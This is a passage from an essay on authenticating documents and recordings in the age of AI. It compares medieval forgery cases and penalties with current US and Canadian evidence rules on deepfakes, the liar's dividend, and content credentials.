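A detector's "AI" label is also weaker evidence than an anachronism. Most detectors give a score and no evidence that anyone else can check, whereas readers could look up Valla's "satraps" for themselves. General-purpose models quote passages and give reasons, but the reasons can be poor. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots existed, although dates are among the easiest things to forge. When it used this argument on texts in which AI had put human ideas into words, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 per cent.

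### AI-made historical documents

*The Spectre of AI-Generated Historical Documents*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, asks how soon AI will be able to produce entirely realistic historical documents with authentic-looking text. Image generators already imitate the texture and damage of old photographic paper. Wu and colleagues add that current generators can produce readable text and document-style layouts, and some can work from up to fourteen reference pictures.

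A forger could use the same references to make several documents that support one another. This could undermine one of historians' better tests, which is whether documents from unconnected archives agree. Fedeli expects that forgers could also have AI invent the irregularities of an early manuscript, then copy them by hand onto real parchment.

A forger could use software made for historians to improve the wording. Programs like the Toronto one date English charters by their phrases, so a forger could revise a draft until the program gave the right decade. That would not correct factual mistakes, and anyone who claimed to have an original would still need convincing parchment and ink. But most of Louis the Pious's charters survive only as later copies, and historians often work from scans. If a supposed copy turned up only as a scan, a historian could judge only the wording and the image,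 and AI could have made both.

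## Who had to prove that a document was genuine, and who must now?

In medieval church courts, people who relied on a document usually needed a proper seal or living witnesses. If they had either, their opponents had to show that the document was false. American courts require less from someone who offers a recording as evidence, and nobody has to prove that a recording is genuine before posting it on social media.

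### Penalties for using a forged letter

According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, church law presumed that anyone who used a forged papal letter had either forged it or arranged the forgery. The judge therefore did not have to find the forger, since the person who stood to gain was usually in front of him. The presumption also gave people a strong reason to check a letter before relying on it.

| Who | Penalty under Innocent III's rules of 1198 and 1201 |
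|---|---|
| Someone who forged a papal letter, or helped to | Excommunication; a clerk also lost his rank and went to the secular authorities for punishment |
| A clerk who used a forged letter | Loss of rank and of the church post that gave him an income |
| A layman who used a forged letter | Excommunication |
| A holder who did not destroy a forged letter or hand it over within twenty days | Excommunication |

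Church lawyers saw forgery as an offence against public order, so the penalties did not depend on how much damage it had done. They considered it worse when an official committed it, and the papal government convicted two members of its staff in 1489 and executed them.

Secular courts could be just as harsh. *The art of writing*, from the National Archives in Krakow, reports that in 1400 a resident of Kraków was sentenced to burn at the stake for forgery. When Polish courts disbelieved a document, they cut the parchment and broke the seal so that nobody could use it again.

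### Why forgery could still pay

It is unclear how often courts imposed these penalties. The known examples are single cases, and a burning was much more likely to leave a record than a quiet reprimand.

In *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century*, Karn describes forgeries from Breamore, Christchurch and probably Reading, but no punishment for any of them. Breamore even profited, giving up its claim to Sopley church in the early 1170s in return for forty pounds of wax a year from Christchurch. Several decades later, Breamore gave up two hides of land at Stanpit for six marks (£4) a year. Karn considers its claims to these properties flimsy, but its forged charter of Henry I listed them and had helped it get a genuine royal confirmation. Christchurch presumably preferred a modest annual payment to further argument.

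The prior of Breamore had to place his hands between those of the bishop of Exeter and promise not to reopen the Sopley dispute. But his priory's archive held a second forgery, in the name of the knight Orricus, that the priory could have used to reopen it. As far as Karn can tell, nobody ever used this forgery.

### How American courts admit a recording

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires a party to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. The judge does not have to believe that the item is genuine. Testimony from someone familiar with the item is usually enough, and the jury then decides whether it is genuine. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

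Under Rule 902, some documents need no supporting testimony, including public records with an official signature and a government seal. In May 2026 the committee voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on adding the records of Native American tribes to the rule, partly so that tribal officials would not have to travel long distances to vouch for them. A seal still leaves it to the other side to challenge a document, as it did in a medieval court.

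State courts have similar rules. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes the Iowa Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Amyda*. A woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that made the video. The defendant argued that it might be a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, but offered no evidence that anyone had altered it. The court held that the woman's testimony was enough to admit the video, and upheld the conviction.

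The system depends on judges and jurors being able to recognise a fake, or at least to know when they can't. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier call this an unstated premise of the federal rules in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). People often misjudged pictures in Tan and colleagues' experiment, so the premise looks weak.

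### Old documents in the right place

American courts also have a special rule for old documents, Rule 901(b)(8). A document or a set of computer data counts as authenticated if it meets three conditions:

- It is at least 20 years old.
- Its condition raises no suspicion.
- It was in a place where a genuine one would probably be.

The rule relies on custody, as archivists do, and on the idea that few forgers wait twenty years to use a document. Medieval monasteries were an exception. A charter that Westminster Abbey forged in the 1130s would have met all three conditions by 1160, since the abbey's archive was where a royal grant to the abbey belonged. A fake recording filed in a plausible place today could likewise qualify in 2046.

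A separate rule on hearsay, meaning statements made outside court, governs whether a court may rely on a document's contents. The rule used to let courts accept statements in any authenticated document more than 20 years old. Since 2017 it has covered only documents from before 1998, because the rule-makers feared a flood of old electronic files.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

Furman's committee has been studying AI-generated evidence for three years. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that 931 (45 per cent) replied, and that only 15 of them had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

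The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which a confidential informant had given the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough for a grand jury to indict someone. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI, and the records of the dismissed case contain no ruling on whether the recordings were authentic.

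The committee decided that it did not yet need to change the rules, but it has drafted a Rule 901(c) to keep in reserve.

| Stage | Who has to act | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A party offers a recording | That party | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| The other side says that AI fabricated it | The challenger | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated all or part of it |
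| The challenger succeeds | The party offering it | Proof that persuades the judge it is more likely than not genuine |
| The judge admits it | Either side | Arguments and evidence to persuade the jury |

The draft combines two medieval practices. In 1207 Innocent III dismissed objections about a long-tailed S as frivolous, and under the draft an unsupported claim that a recording is a deepfake would also fail. But if a challenger had good reason to doubt the recording, the burden would move back to the person relying on it. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would then not normally be enough, because a good fake could fool the witness too.

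Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight kinds of fact that might support a challenge. They include odd or missing metadata, inconsistent times, gaps in custody, the absence of the original file and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

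At the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method would exist for detecting AI images. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on content credentials or watermarks, so their companies have an interest in provenance systems, but their pessimism fits the test results for detectors.

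A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees was produced by AI, such as the result of a face-recognition search. A party that offered such evidence without an expert would have to show that it met the reliability standard for expert testimony. In June 2026 the judiciary's Standing Committee sent the proposal back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. In early November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

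### Canada

Canada has also left its rules in place. Under the Canada Evidence Act, anyone who offers an electronic document must produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. This is close to the American standard. The act also presumes that a document is intact if the opposing party stored it, or if an outsider stored it in the ordinary course of business. Neither would normally have a reason to alter it in favour of the person relying on it.

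In 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published non-binding guidance on applying these principles to AI. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the guidance warns judges about fake evidence that passes as genuine and genuine evidence that someone calls fake. It says judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration, and should decide on the rest of the evidence. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that lawyers expect Canadian courts to see more fake evidence and more false claims of fakery.

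### The liar's dividend

When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a dishonest person can call a genuine recording fake and hope that enough people believe the claim. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend."

In 2023, the family of a driver who had died in a Tesla wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about his recorded statements on the safety of the company's Autopilot system. Tesla's lawyers said that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was often the subject of deepfakes. The judge was troubled that this argument would let famous people disown whatever they had said in public, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions.

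Other judges have been more lenient. Mitchell, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, describes a trial in which the court let the defence ask a government agent whether AI had manipulated a video, although the defence lawyer could offer nothing to support the idea.

The best-known experiments are by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). They told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals and gave them invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The false claim worked when people read about the scandal but was largely ineffective when they saw it on video. The experiments predate widely available, convincing AI video, so the result for video may no longer hold.

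A simple calculation shows when a false denial should work. Let *b* be the share of damaging recordings that are fake, *g* the share of people who deny a genuine one, and *f* the share who deny a fake one. After a denial:

chance that the recording is genuine = (1 − b)g / ((1 − b)g + bf)

Suppose that 10 per cent of damaging recordings are fake and that everyone who appears in a fake denies it.

| Share of people who deny a genuine recording | Chance that a recording is genuine after a denial |
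|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

A false denial works best when few people lie. If everyone denies everything, the audience learns nothing from a denial, and the chance that a damaging recording is genuine stays at 90 per cent. That also hurts the victims of real fakes, because their denials no longer help them. Liars do benefit, however, when fakes are more common. If 30 per cent of damaging recordings were fake instead of 10 per cent, the chance that one is genuine would fall to 70 per cent when everyone denies everything.

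Courts can penalise baseless claims that evidence is fake. According to the committee's draft note, judges can already exclude general demonstrations of how easily evidence can be faked. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer argued without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

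Maura Grossman, a lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters, fears that too many warnings will make jurors cynical about legitimate evidence, while jurors with no guidance might improvise their own ways of examining recordings.

### Should people doubt whatever has no mark?

One response to cheap fakes is to treat a picture or recording as doubtful unless it has a signed credential or someone trustworthy vouches for it. Starling Lab argues that because AI is cheap and investigation is expensive, people can no longer treat pictures as real until someone proves them fake. If a forger can make a thousand pictures while a fact-checker examines one, fact-checkers can never catch up. It therefore makes sense to ask whoever publishes a picture to show where it came from, since they are usually best placed to know.

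The presumption would also give people a reason to keep credentials. Susser and colleagues observe that stripping a credential will keep working unless viewers treat its absence as suspicious. But then everyone would have to sign both genuine and artificial content, and every platform would have to preserve and read the signatures. Susser and colleagues doubt that such an orderly system suits an environment where some people are trying to cheat.

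If pictures without a credential were presumed suspect, almost every picture would now be in doubt, because hardly any have one. People with older or cheaper phones would be hurt most, while large companies could afford systems that document every file. Brinsa warns that courts will rely more and more on records of how a file came to exist, and that someone usually owns those records.

People who film abuses would have a particular difficulty, because they may need to remain anonymous and may remove the time, place or device name to avoid reprisals. C2PA allows people to remove such details from a credential, but only if the device made one. Some of Capra's signs of fabrication also appear in ordinary bystander footage, which often reaches a lawyer through a messaging app without its metadata or the original file. A court that gave these signs much weight would come close to presuming that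 unmarked recordings were doubtful, a presumption the draft rule rejects.

Older recordings and photographs have no marks either. Archives can vouch for some of them, such as the video testimony that the USC Shoah Foundation recorded from Holocaust survivors in the 1990s. Nobody can do the same for most home videos and family photographs, and it is too late to sign them at the time they were made.

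As with a missing entry in a register, the presumption against unmarked material is more reasonable when it applies to a single source that always marks its work. If a bank signed every message it sent, its customers could safely distrust an unsigned message in its name. Bystanders have never shared such a practice.

### Faked photographs in the newspapers

Most people judge pictures outside court. The philosopher Regina Rini has argued that video lets viewers check what other people tell them by seeing the event for themselves. If fakes become common, viewers will lose this check and have to trust whoever made the video.

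Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) tests this idea against the American press of the 1880s and 1890s. Newspapers had employed engravers to copy photographs, and the engravers often embellished them. When new printing methods allowed newspapers to reproduce photographs directly, journalists kept altering them. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that all photographs were altered to some degree before they appeared in a newspaper, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes".

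The essay draws on the historian Andie Tucher, who found that photographers argued among themselves about what was acceptable and developed shared rules and a professional identity, later known as photojournalism. Readers could then rely on the habits of a profession without knowing who had taken a picture. If Rini were right, readers would have stopped trusting news photographs in general and relied on particular photographers.

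This is encouraging, but the evidence mostly concerns photographers, and nobody surveyed newspaper readers in the 1890s. The rules also spread slowly. In the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic* still passed off composite pictures, made with actors and staged backgrounds, as genuine photographs of scandals. The rules worked on people who had a career or a newspaper's name to protect, and an anonymous account that posts an AI-generated video has neither. Trust may therefore move to publishers and professions that can lose their reputation, which would help newspapers more than unknown witnesses.

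### Disputes without a judge

One advantage medieval disputes over forged documents had over most arguments about online media was that they could go before bodies able to summon people, hear both sides and announce a result that the parties were supposed to obey. A synod at Winchester, the bishop of Exeter acting for the pope, and the court of the earl of Devon each dealt with part of the quarrel between Breamore and Christchurch.

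In a medieval dispute, everyone also knew which priory had produced the charter and what it stood to gain, and the two religious houses remained neighbours after the case ended. Someone who sees a video online may not know who made it or why, and the person who posted it may have copied it from someone else.

Medieval disputes also left plenty of time to investigate. Breamore's disputes over Whitsbury and Sopley each lasted for decades. A false video can do damage in an afternoon, for example on the day before an election, and viewers usually decide what to believe before anyone has investigated.

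Delay gave the other side a chance to find old documents and local witnesses, as Christchurch did for Sopley, though courts and kings still accepted many forgeries. A court could also take a rejected document out of use, as the Polish courts did by cutting the parchment and breaking the seal. Online, a fact-checker can publish a correction, but people can keep sharing copies of the fake.
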